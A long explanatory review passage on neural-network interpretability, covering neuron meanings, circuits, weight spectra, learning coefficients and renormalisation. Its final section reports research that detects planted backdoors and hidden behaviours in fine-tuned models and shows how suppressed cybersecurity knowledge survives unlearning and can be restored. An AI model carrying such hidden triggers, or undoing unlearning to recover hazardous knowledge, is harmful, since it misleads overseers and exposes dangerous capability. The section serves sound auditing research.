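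Weights are much easier to read if a neuron's meanings grew from one another than if they are an arbitrary collection, as in superposition. Knowing the original meaning then gives us a reasonable idea of where to look for the others. With an arbitrary collection, we could learn almost nothing from a connection to the neuron until we had found every meaning.

But a long enough chain can connect almost anything. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. A chain that researchers put together afterwards is weak evidence, and the order in which the responses appear during training is much stronger. Cammarata says the neurons he has watched did grow this way. When he retrained the original InceptionV1, even the least readable neurons he could find were spreading to related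 things.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's team estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. They found similar results in models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2. As DeepTech深科技 points out, the two projects used different models, tools and standards, so the difference in their results doesn't measure progress.

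The estimate also depends on the threshold below which activations aren't counted. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. One tool assigned it an unrelated function because the tool looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, but he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

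Counting each pole separately can also hide superposition. The invented layer with sports cars and poodles at opposite poles would count as perfectly clean, because each pole represents only one feature. Yet it is a textbook case of superposition, and one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues' toy networks learned. It would also cause interference in the weights. If a later "vehicle" neuron has a positive weight from the sports-car pole, every poodle counts against "vehicle" by the same weight.

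A blind test avoids some of the arguments about definitions. One AI agent described a neuron, and another, which had no access to the neuron, used the description to write texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. Across 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others, counting only descriptions that the researchers could evaluate. The test catches wrong descriptions but can easily miss incomplete ones, because the second agent only tests meanings that the description includes.

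高 also reports that SAE features responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the neurons did. This casts some doubt on the claim that SAEs untangle neurons. But a broad feature isn't necessarily bad, and hierarchical SAEs are designed to preserve broad features.

### Circuits made of neurons

Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already made a case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), which compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers scored every neuron's contribution on 300 pairs of singular and plural examples, kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the rest at their average activations.

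They then measured, on new examples, how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained when only the circuit ran normally. Suppose the full model scores "have" 4 points above "has", and this margin drops to 0 when every neuron is held at its average. If the margin is 3.8 with only the circuit running normally, the circuit is 3.8/4, or 95%, faithful. They also ran the opposite test, holding the circuit's neurons at their averages and checking that the preference disappeared.

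About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, so circuits needed about as few neurons as SAE features. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP block's output, in which every coordinate mixes many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better scoring method closed the remaining gap with SAEs. On questions that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons handled the separate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

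These circuits concern one choice between two words. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, tested the whole prediction on ordinary text, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The neurons that remain active differ from token to token, so 92% of the model's neurons couldn't be removed permanently.

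A rise of 2.9% may also matter more than it sounds. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training. The comparison is rough because the models are very different, but it is a reason not to treat weak activations as noise.

Tigges and colleagues defined a neuron's functions by its place in circuits. They traced which earlier neurons caused the neuron's important activations and which later neurons used them, then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

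A language model given only a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text is usually about something else. Predicting the activations token by token is harder. When the researchers replaced an ablated neuron's activations with predicted ones, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, though only for the neuron's strong activations.

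### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap looked at a neuron's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its inputs have little in common, and the automatic description of when it activates doesn't include "John".

Shone and Dunlap read these effects with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens averages the effects of small changes in a layer over many tokens, then uses that average to list the words a direction promotes. Noisy tokens can distort the average, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*, so some readings may be wrong. With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated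 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The "John" neuron has one function by this standard, but at least two when classified by what activates it. A map of the network needs both descriptions, because a neuron's incoming weights relate to what activates it and its outgoing weights relate to what it affects.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This matters for reading weights because a neuron's contribution stays in the residual stream, and if its meaning changed from layer to layer, every long-distance connection would need a separate translation.

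However, the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards one of four tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. This vector was trained to do this, so ordinary neurons may behave more simply. But we can't assume that a neuron's output means the same thing at every strength just because its output vector is fixed.

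### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The reply fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply. The same happened in every family of dense models, in which all tokens pass through the same MLP blocks:

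| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons, because choosing between "have" and "has" takes far less of the model than predicting every word in a text. The figures show how much someone would have to read to explain one full prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder used about 235 features per token, although Ameisen and colleagues didn't apply the same error limit.

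The reply also found that the 92.2% figure leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that a router picks for each token. Tigges and colleagues left this shared expert intact. When its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss.

Routing can also make neurons look more selective. An expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends to that expert, and these may already be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

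The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and tokens known to cause strange behaviour. An explanation that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that safety researchers care about. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

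### From a list of neurons to a map

Other researchers doubted that readable neurons would change much, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects some of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

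Combinations of neurons clearly matter for facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Combinations may also matter for general concepts. If a large network has neurons for particular kinds of car instead of a single car neuron, a later neuron that uses the general concept has to combine input from all of them, and a list of neurons wouldn't show that they belong together.

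Making the list is already practical for smaller models. *Neuron Persona Library* covers all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. It records the model's replies to "Who are you?" with each neuron pushed up and then down, and 34,220 of the 884,736 replies gave an identity other than an AI. Pushing up one neuron in layer 7 made the model reply that it was a smallpox virus. Visitors to the site can search the replies, but it covers only one prompt, no person has checked the labels, and it doesn't show how the neurons work together.

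The connections are a bigger problem. About 95 billion pairs of those neurons are in different layers. With two virtual weights per pair, that makes 190 billion direct connections in a model with about 8 billion parameters. The neurons far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, so many of these connections are probably interference. The tiny transformer's useless connection from "IN" to "utions" ran directly between two tokens, so a connection can be interference even when the units at both ends are clear. Attention would also need its own explanation, because its heads are not neurons.

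Researchers also have no agreed way to decide where one circuit ends and another begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, first treated this as a detail to formalise later but came to see it as the central problem.

Cammarata's experiments with network size suggest one way to look for groups. If one neuron in a small network corresponds to several in a larger one, the small network's neurons could serve as general categories and the larger network's neurons as their members. These groups would come from ordinary training, unlike the levels of a hierarchical SAE. The approach would work only with a reliable way to match neurons between networks, and only if concepts in large language models split as neatly as the car neurons did.

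## Statistical summaries of a whole network's weights

A direct map of Qwen3-8B's neurons would contain about 190 billion connections, far more than anyone could read. Physicists can't follow every molecule in a gas, but they can measure its temperature and pressure. Several research groups are looking for comparable quantities that would summarise a layer or a whole neural network without identifying its individual parts. Such a quantity is usually easier to calculate than a circuit. Interpreting it is harder, because two networks can have the same summary and do different things.

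### The spectrum of a weight matrix

A weight matrix stretches some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged. These are the directions it stretches most and least. The two stretching factors, 3 and 1, are the matrix's singular values. Their squares, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues of *W*<sup>T</sup>*W*, and a list of these values is the matrix's spectrum.

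A spectrum alone can't identify a circuit because it leaves out which directions the matrix stretches. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) also has singular values of 3 and 1, but it triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged, whereas the earlier matrix mixes the two.

A weight matrix's spectrum can show that the matrix isn't random. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with limited variation, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that almost all the eigenvalues fall within a fixed range. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a series of phases in which training changes this pattern. In some phases, a few large eigenvalues stand apart from a random-looking bulk. In the last, called "heavy-tailed", the eigenvalues vary so widely in size that no threshold separates signal from noise.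 Their *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) reports that training with smaller batches moved a network's spectra towards the heavy-tailed phase as its accuracy rose.

They described the tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues near *λ* is proportional to *λ*<sup>−*α*</sup>. If *α* is 2, eigenvalues near 20 are a quarter as common as those near 10, and if *α* is 4, they are a sixteenth as common. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Martin and Mahoney interpret a heavy tail as a sign that the layer has learned correlations at many scales, and expect better models to have smaller exponents. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarises the usual reading, in which an exponent between 2 and 4 indicates a well-trained layer, a lower one indicates overfitting, and a higher one indicates too little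 training.

### Predicting quality without data

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of public models, using published accuracies and no training or test data. Their main measure multiplies each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results:

*α̂* = average of (*α* × log *λ*<sub>max</sub>).

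They compared it with two simpler measures, one based on the sum of a layer's squared weights and the other on its largest eigenvalue alone. The table gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each measure explained (*R*<sup>2</sup>) within four series of image classifiers.

| Series | Models | Squared weights | Largest eigenvalue | *α̂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
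| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

All three measures tracked accuracy, and in two of the series the largest eigenvalue tracked it more closely than *α̂* did. Most series have only four to six models, so a high *R*<sup>2</sup> is fairly easy to get.

The exponent was more useful for spotting a badly trained model. OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 small have the same architecture, but GPT-2 small had more and better training data. Lower *α̂* should mean a better model, yet GPT scored 7.01 and GPT-2 small 9.62. Some of GPT's layers had abnormally small largest eigenvalues, which offset their large exponents. For example, a layer with an exponent of 6 and a log largest eigenvalue of 0.5 contributes 3 to the average, while a better-trained layer with values of 3 and 1.5 contributes 4.5. The plain average of *α* ranked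 the two models correctly, but someone who didn't already know which model was better would have had to choose between the two metrics.

Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing different architectures, and *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) shows why. Measures based on the shape of the spectrum, such as *α*, worked well among networks of the same depth but could fail when networks of different depths were pooled. For example, two shallow networks might have exponents of 2.5 and 3 and accuracies of 80% and 78%, while two deep ones have exponents of 3.5 and 4 and accuracies of 90% and 88%. Within each pair, the network with the smaller exponent is more accurate, but across all four, larger exponents generally go with higher accuracy. Measures of scale worked on the pooled networks but could fail within one depth. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization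 metrics* (2022) found that trends could reverse in this way among translation models too.

Researchers also dispute whether the tails follow a power law. Other distributions can look like one on a logarithmic plot, as the translation study notes. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied stricter statistical tests and found that most of the spectra it considered had no well-defined exponent. It concluded that most singular values remain random after training, and that a few large ones and their directions hold what the network has learned. A fitted *α* could still be useful in that case, but the physical theory behind it would have much less support.

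Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, derived the exponent from statistical mechanics, with 2 as the ideal value. They tested the theory's assumptions in detail on a three-layer network and compared its quality measures on larger models. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (October 2026) still described the earlier theories as phenomenological, meaning that they start from the observed pattern without deriving it from how networks learn. The paper set out to explain statistically why heavy-tailed spectra are linked to model quality. So far, the exponent correlates with quality and can help researchers choose which layer to examine, but it doesn't show what that layer computes.

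### What random noise does to rank

Researchers also use spectra to study fine-tuning. They subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and count how many directions the difference uses. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) showed that this count depends heavily on the counting method.

One way to estimate a matrix's rank is to count the singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. Another measure, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. For singular values of 3 and 1, the count is 2, but the stable rank is only 10/9, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates. Altaf applied both measures to weight updates of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and expressed the results as shares of the highest possible rank.

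| Update | Simple count | Stable rank | Strongest direction's share of squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Training on Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Training on scrambled Wikipedia | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

The update from instruction training looks almost like noise by the simple count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. This shape is not specific to instruction training, since training on Wikipedia gives nearly the same figures and training on text with its words in random order gives the most concentrated update of all. Training on human preferences also gives the same shape, whether the labels are real or half of them have been swapped at random.

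Altaf used these baselines to re-examine the claim that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of a model's weights. A random update of the same size also barely changed the rank, but it cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 60% to 5%, so a stable spectrum is not evidence that the model's behaviour is stable.

Adding directions recovers some of the missing information. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) studied LoRA adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding a product of two small matrices to each frozen weight matrix. In a pilot study, the researchers could not identify an adapter's training objective from the size and shape of its spectrum. They then added the angles between each adapter's main directions and those of normal adapters.

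### A universal weight subspace

If directions carry the information, different models might turn out to use the same ones. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, argue that networks with the same architecture do, largely regardless of their task, training data or random starting weights. They analysed over 1,200 models, including 500 vision transformers and 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. Their method treats each layer separately:

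1. Stack the layer's weight matrices from all the models and subtract an average.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in the stack.
3. Keep the strongest directions and record each model's coordinates along them.
4. Rebuild the models from these coordinates and test them.

For the Mistral adapters, 16 or fewer directions held most of the information in every layer. Rebuilt image classifiers lost some accuracy:

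| Models | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, familiar cases | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision transformers, new cases | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50s trained separately from scratch, new tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

The researchers also trained vision transformers for new tasks by adjusting about 10,000 coordinates instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, was 90.1%, compared with 92.8% for full training. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 90.1%, raising the error rate about eightfold.

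The ResNet result matters most for the claim of universality, because many public models are fine-tuned copies of one original and would resemble each other anyway. Subtracting an average doesn't always remove this resemblance. One version of the method averages across a dimension of the weight matrix as well as across models, which can leave much of a shared starting point in place. But the ResNet test involved only nine models, and the collection was poorly suited to estimating a subspace, according to the researchers' own data-free score. For the Mistral adapters, they compared the main directions with the leftover ones, which did far worse. This is a weak control because the leftover directions hold less of the variation by construction.

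Kaushik and colleagues also prove a theorem about how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. They point out that the theorem doesn't establish that a small shared subspace exists.

*LoRASpace* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test, although its purpose was to combine adapters efficiently. It measured how many directions a pool of adapters needs to keep 99% of its squared size, then divided this by the total the adapters would need if none of them overlapped. For 48 adapters trained on varied tasks on LLaMA-2-7B, the total was 384 and the pool needed 368, or 96%. Random adapters with matching spectra needed about as many. For 48 adapters trained on related language tasks, the ratio was 62%, and the pool needed about 30% fewer directions than random adapters with matching spectra.

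Three pools of adapters for image generators had even lower ratios, between 46% and 57%. For the pool on the newest generator, however, the low ratio is weak evidence of sharing, because random adapters needed almost as few directions. This can happen when a layer is narrow. If a layer is 40 dimensions wide and ten adapters use eight directions each, the total is 80, but the layer has room for only 40, so the ratio can't exceed 50% even if the adapters have nothing in common.

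These results suggest that overlap depends on how related the tasks are, which would make the subspace less than universal. They don't refute Kaushik and colleagues, because keeping 99% of the variation is a stricter standard than keeping most of it, and the adapters were different. *Position* (2026), which argues for training AI systems to generate weights, calls the evidence for universal subspaces promising but preliminary. Even a universal subspace would only narrow down where mechanisms can be, and researchers would still have to find out what each direction does.

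### How flat the loss is around a trained network

Another kind of summary describes how the loss changes when the weights change slightly. In a network with redundant parts, many small changes to the weights don't affect the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights can change in this way. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same function.

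Imagine all the settings near the trained weights whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as *ε*<sup>*λ*</sup>, and the exponent *λ* is the LLC. (It has no connection with the eigenvalues above, which share the symbol.) Three losses with two weights, *x* and *y*, show how it works:

- For *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup>, the region is a disc with an area of *πε*, so the LLC is 1.
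- For *x*<sup>2</sup>, the second weight has no effect. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to √*ε*, and the LLC is 1/2.
- For *x*<sup>4</sup>, the second weight again has no effect and the first has little effect near zero. The width of the strip is proportional to *ε*<sup>1/4</sup>, and the LLC is 1/4.

A lower LLC means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer details of the weights matter. Counting parameters would give 2 in all three cases.

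Nobody can measure such a volume in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore estimate it by letting the weights wander. A sampling algorithm adds noise to the weights while the loss and a gentle pull keep them near the starting point *w*\*. The estimate is

*λ̂* = *nβ* × (average loss while wandering − loss at *w*\*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *β*, usually 1/log *n*, controls how far the weights can wander. For the *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup> loss, the average rise in loss is 1/(*nβ*), so the formula gives 1, as it should. In a real network the estimate also depends on the sampler's settings, including its step size and the strength of the pull. Comparisons between parts of one network, or between stages of its training, are safer than any single value.

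Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant was enough to mislead spectral clustering, but it doesn't change the true LLC. It can change the estimated LLC, because the sampler adds noise of the same size to every weight and pulls every weight toward its trained value with equal strength.

A single number for a whole network doesn't describe its individual parts. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and their collaborators therefore developed refined LLCs, which they compute by varying only one component's weights or measuring the loss on only one type of text. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), they tracked these values for each attention head of a two-layer language model during training.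 The values changed differently for heads that ended up with different jobs, such as copying repeated patterns or attending to the previous token. Through this analysis, the researchers also discovered a circuit for memorised multi-token phrases.

### Susceptibilities

Refined LLCs show how much a component's weights matter, but two heads can matter equally for different reasons. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, separate such heads by changing the data. If the training mixture contained slightly more computer code, some heads would respond more than others. The susceptibility of a component measures this response without any retraining:

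*χ* = −*nβ* × Cov(*φ*, Δ*L*).

Here *φ* is the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary, Δ*L* is the loss on code minus the loss on the ordinary mixture, and Cov is the covariance of *φ* and Δ*L* over the samples. If changes to a head that raise the ordinary loss tend to raise the loss on code even more, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative.

Each head then has a list of susceptibilities, one for each type of data. In a language model with three million parameters, the main patterns in these lists separated induction heads from heads that handle memorised phrases. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) applied the same idea to individual tokens and mapped them at successive stages of training. The maps developed a stable overall shape and showed the induction circuit forming. They also showed an unexpected group of tokens, the "spacing fin", which involves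 counting spaces.

These methods reveal more about mechanisms than weight spectra do, because they can group components and identify the data on which each group matters. But they don't explain how a head produces its output. The researchers could recognise the induction heads because earlier work had established what such heads do, and a group that didn't match a known type would still need a circuit analysis. The evidence comes from very small models with few heads, so it is unclear how distinct the groups would be in a large model.

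### Removing detail one scale at a time

Spectra, subspaces and learning coefficients all discard detail, on the assumption that what remains is enough. Physicists check this kind of assumption systematically using renormalisation. They replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one, adjust the strengths of the interactions to compensate for the removed detail, and repeat.

A row of tiny magnets gives the simplest example. Each magnet points up or down, and neighbours tend to agree, with a strength *K*. Now remove every second magnet by averaging over both of its possible directions. The magnets that remain behave exactly like a row of neighbours with a weaker interaction,

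*K*′ = ½ ln cosh(2*K*).

Starting from *K* = 1, repeated steps reduce *K* to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11. At large enough scales, the magnets are almost independent. Physicists call an interaction irrelevant if it fades in this way and relevant if it grows. The coarse description needs only the relevant interactions.

In a flat grid of magnets, removing some of them by the same procedure creates new interactions between distant ones, which makes the description more complicated instead of simpler. Dropping these interactions simplifies the description but makes it inexact. A poor choice of what to remove from a neural network could cause the same problem.

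Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose building interpretability tools on this framework. A tool would take a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a behaviour to preserve and a permitted error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a limit on how much everything it discarded could affect the behaviour. Using a larger SAE that splits "scientist" into Einstein and Turing already resembles moving to a finer scale, but SAEs don't provide such a limit. The effectiveness measure for virtual weights, which ranks them by their average effect, doesn't provide one either.

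The limit is the most ambitious part of the agenda. Given the coarse description, no change confined to the discarded features should be able to alter the chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Researchers would then not miss a dangerous behaviour because of details they had decided to ignore.

Such a guarantee is much stronger than showing that the discarded features usually don't matter, because an attacker or a rare input could make many small effects add up, as adversarial attacks that exploit interference do. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version is reasonably achievable and treat a strict limit on every discarded component as the ideal.

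They don't claim that neural networks meet the conditions under which renormalisation works in physics. In a magnet, distance provides a natural scale, and interactions between distant parts are weak. Nobody knows the right scale for a language model, though candidates include the length of a passage and the strength of patterns in the activations. A feature can also be "dangerously irrelevant", meaning it shrinks at coarser scales but still decisively affects the behaviour of the whole. A tool that discarded such a feature would produce a description that seemed sound but was wrong.

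The agenda's two main products don't exist yet, and Greenspan and colleagues leave them to future work. One is a toy model that would show how features combine across scales, much as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks showed how features share dimensions. The other is a general tool for real models. No bound of the promised kind exists for a realistic language model.

There are early results on a smaller question, whether a natural ordering of directions picks out meaningful features. PIRAMID, a research programme with similar aims, uses the empirical neural tangent kernel. For two inputs *x* and *x*′, this is

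*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′),

where ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much each weight would change the output on *x*. The kernel is large when the same small adjustment to the weights would raise the output on both inputs. Its eigenvectors group inputs that the network treats alike, and the strongest ones are candidates for the relevant features.

The researchers tried this on small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, a task whose algorithm earlier work had identified. The strongest groups of eigenvectors matched the wave-like features that the algorithm uses. The match improved fastest around the time the networks abruptly began to solve sums they had not seen in training. Each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in the weights. Removing the directions for one set of these features reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions, so they are part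 of how the network gets its answers.

In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the eigenvectors matched known grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the activations did. That result is only a correlation. The clock experiment provides causal evidence, but in a case where the researchers knew which features to look for. Neither experiment measured how much harm the discarded directions could do.

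## What weight structure has revealed about model behaviour

No summary of a whole network can yet rule out a dangerous behaviour. Researchers have made more progress on narrower problems, such as finding out what fine-tuning changed in a model or whether training has really removed a piece of knowledge.

Many of these studies tested a method on behaviour that someone had planted in the model, so the researchers already knew what it should find. This makes the method easy to score, but it can't show that the method would find something nobody was looking for.

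### Hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models

When the original model is available, researchers can compare it with the fine-tuned version, as Shone and Dunlap do neuron by neuron. They interpret each neuron using the passages that activate it most, automated descriptions, and the words it promotes according to the J-lens. Fine-tuning seems to reuse functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so the interpretations still apply afterwards. For example, if fine-tuning strengthens several neurons that promote the names of dishes, the model has probably learned something about food.

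They applied this to backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. They also studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes a blind test of the method on 68 LoRA adapters. Ten were clean, and 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as believing a false fact or assuming the user's gender. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, had no information about how the models were trained. It examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, making 174 audits per set.

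| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

Both improvements came from inspecting what fine-tuning had changed. The neuron readings account for 14 of the 35 percentage points, and the cruder steering method for the other 21.

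One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. Weights should help most in cases like this, because fine-tuning has changed them whether or not a prompt contains the trigger.

The percentages cover only the adapters with a hidden behaviour, so they don't measure how often each auditor would report one in a model that has none. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of the training. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves obvious traces in a model's activations. Most of these traces disappear if the training data also include ordinary text.

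Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were generally better than keyword and similarity searches at recognising harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The main advantage of neurons is that they need no labels or extra training, which matters when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

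### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Some developers try to make models safer through unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. A common test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. If a model's score falls to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, the unlearning seems to have worked.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had already found reason to doubt that unlearning removes facts from a model. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other such facts, which could not be inferred from the first set.

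Shone and Dunlap re-examined 23 models that had undergone unlearning. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

That test uses only output probabilities, but examining the neurons helped to explain how the models suppressed the answers. Under four of the methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. The suppression came from increasing the activations of neurons that were already active on all text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times for TAR.

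Other methods left something like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal computation. These included the methods that looked most successful on the standard test.

The researchers tested these explanations by reversing the changes. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's activations in one direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. The correct answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions before the researchers removed that shift, and on 72% to 84% afterwards. So the probability test alone would apparently have missed much of the knowledge that remained in these models.

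In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also brought back some of the suppressed answers. This probably uncovered the knowledge rather than putting it back, because a few dozen neurons are unlikely to have held all of it. In the companion study of Shone and Dunlap, removing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 新智元. This argument applies only to the answers that came back, and knowledge could still be gone in some of the other models.

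### Weights behind harmful answers

In a 2026 study, Orgad and colleagues started from a known behaviour, harmful generation, and searched for the weights responsible. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's summary, they found that this behaviour depends on a compact set of weights in dense language models, which researchers can prune. That would make it much more localised than one might expect of such a broad capability.

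Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also note that searches like this one work well when researchers know the target behaviour in advance but don't show what else a model contains. They add that even for a known behaviour, the weights that matter may have other uses.

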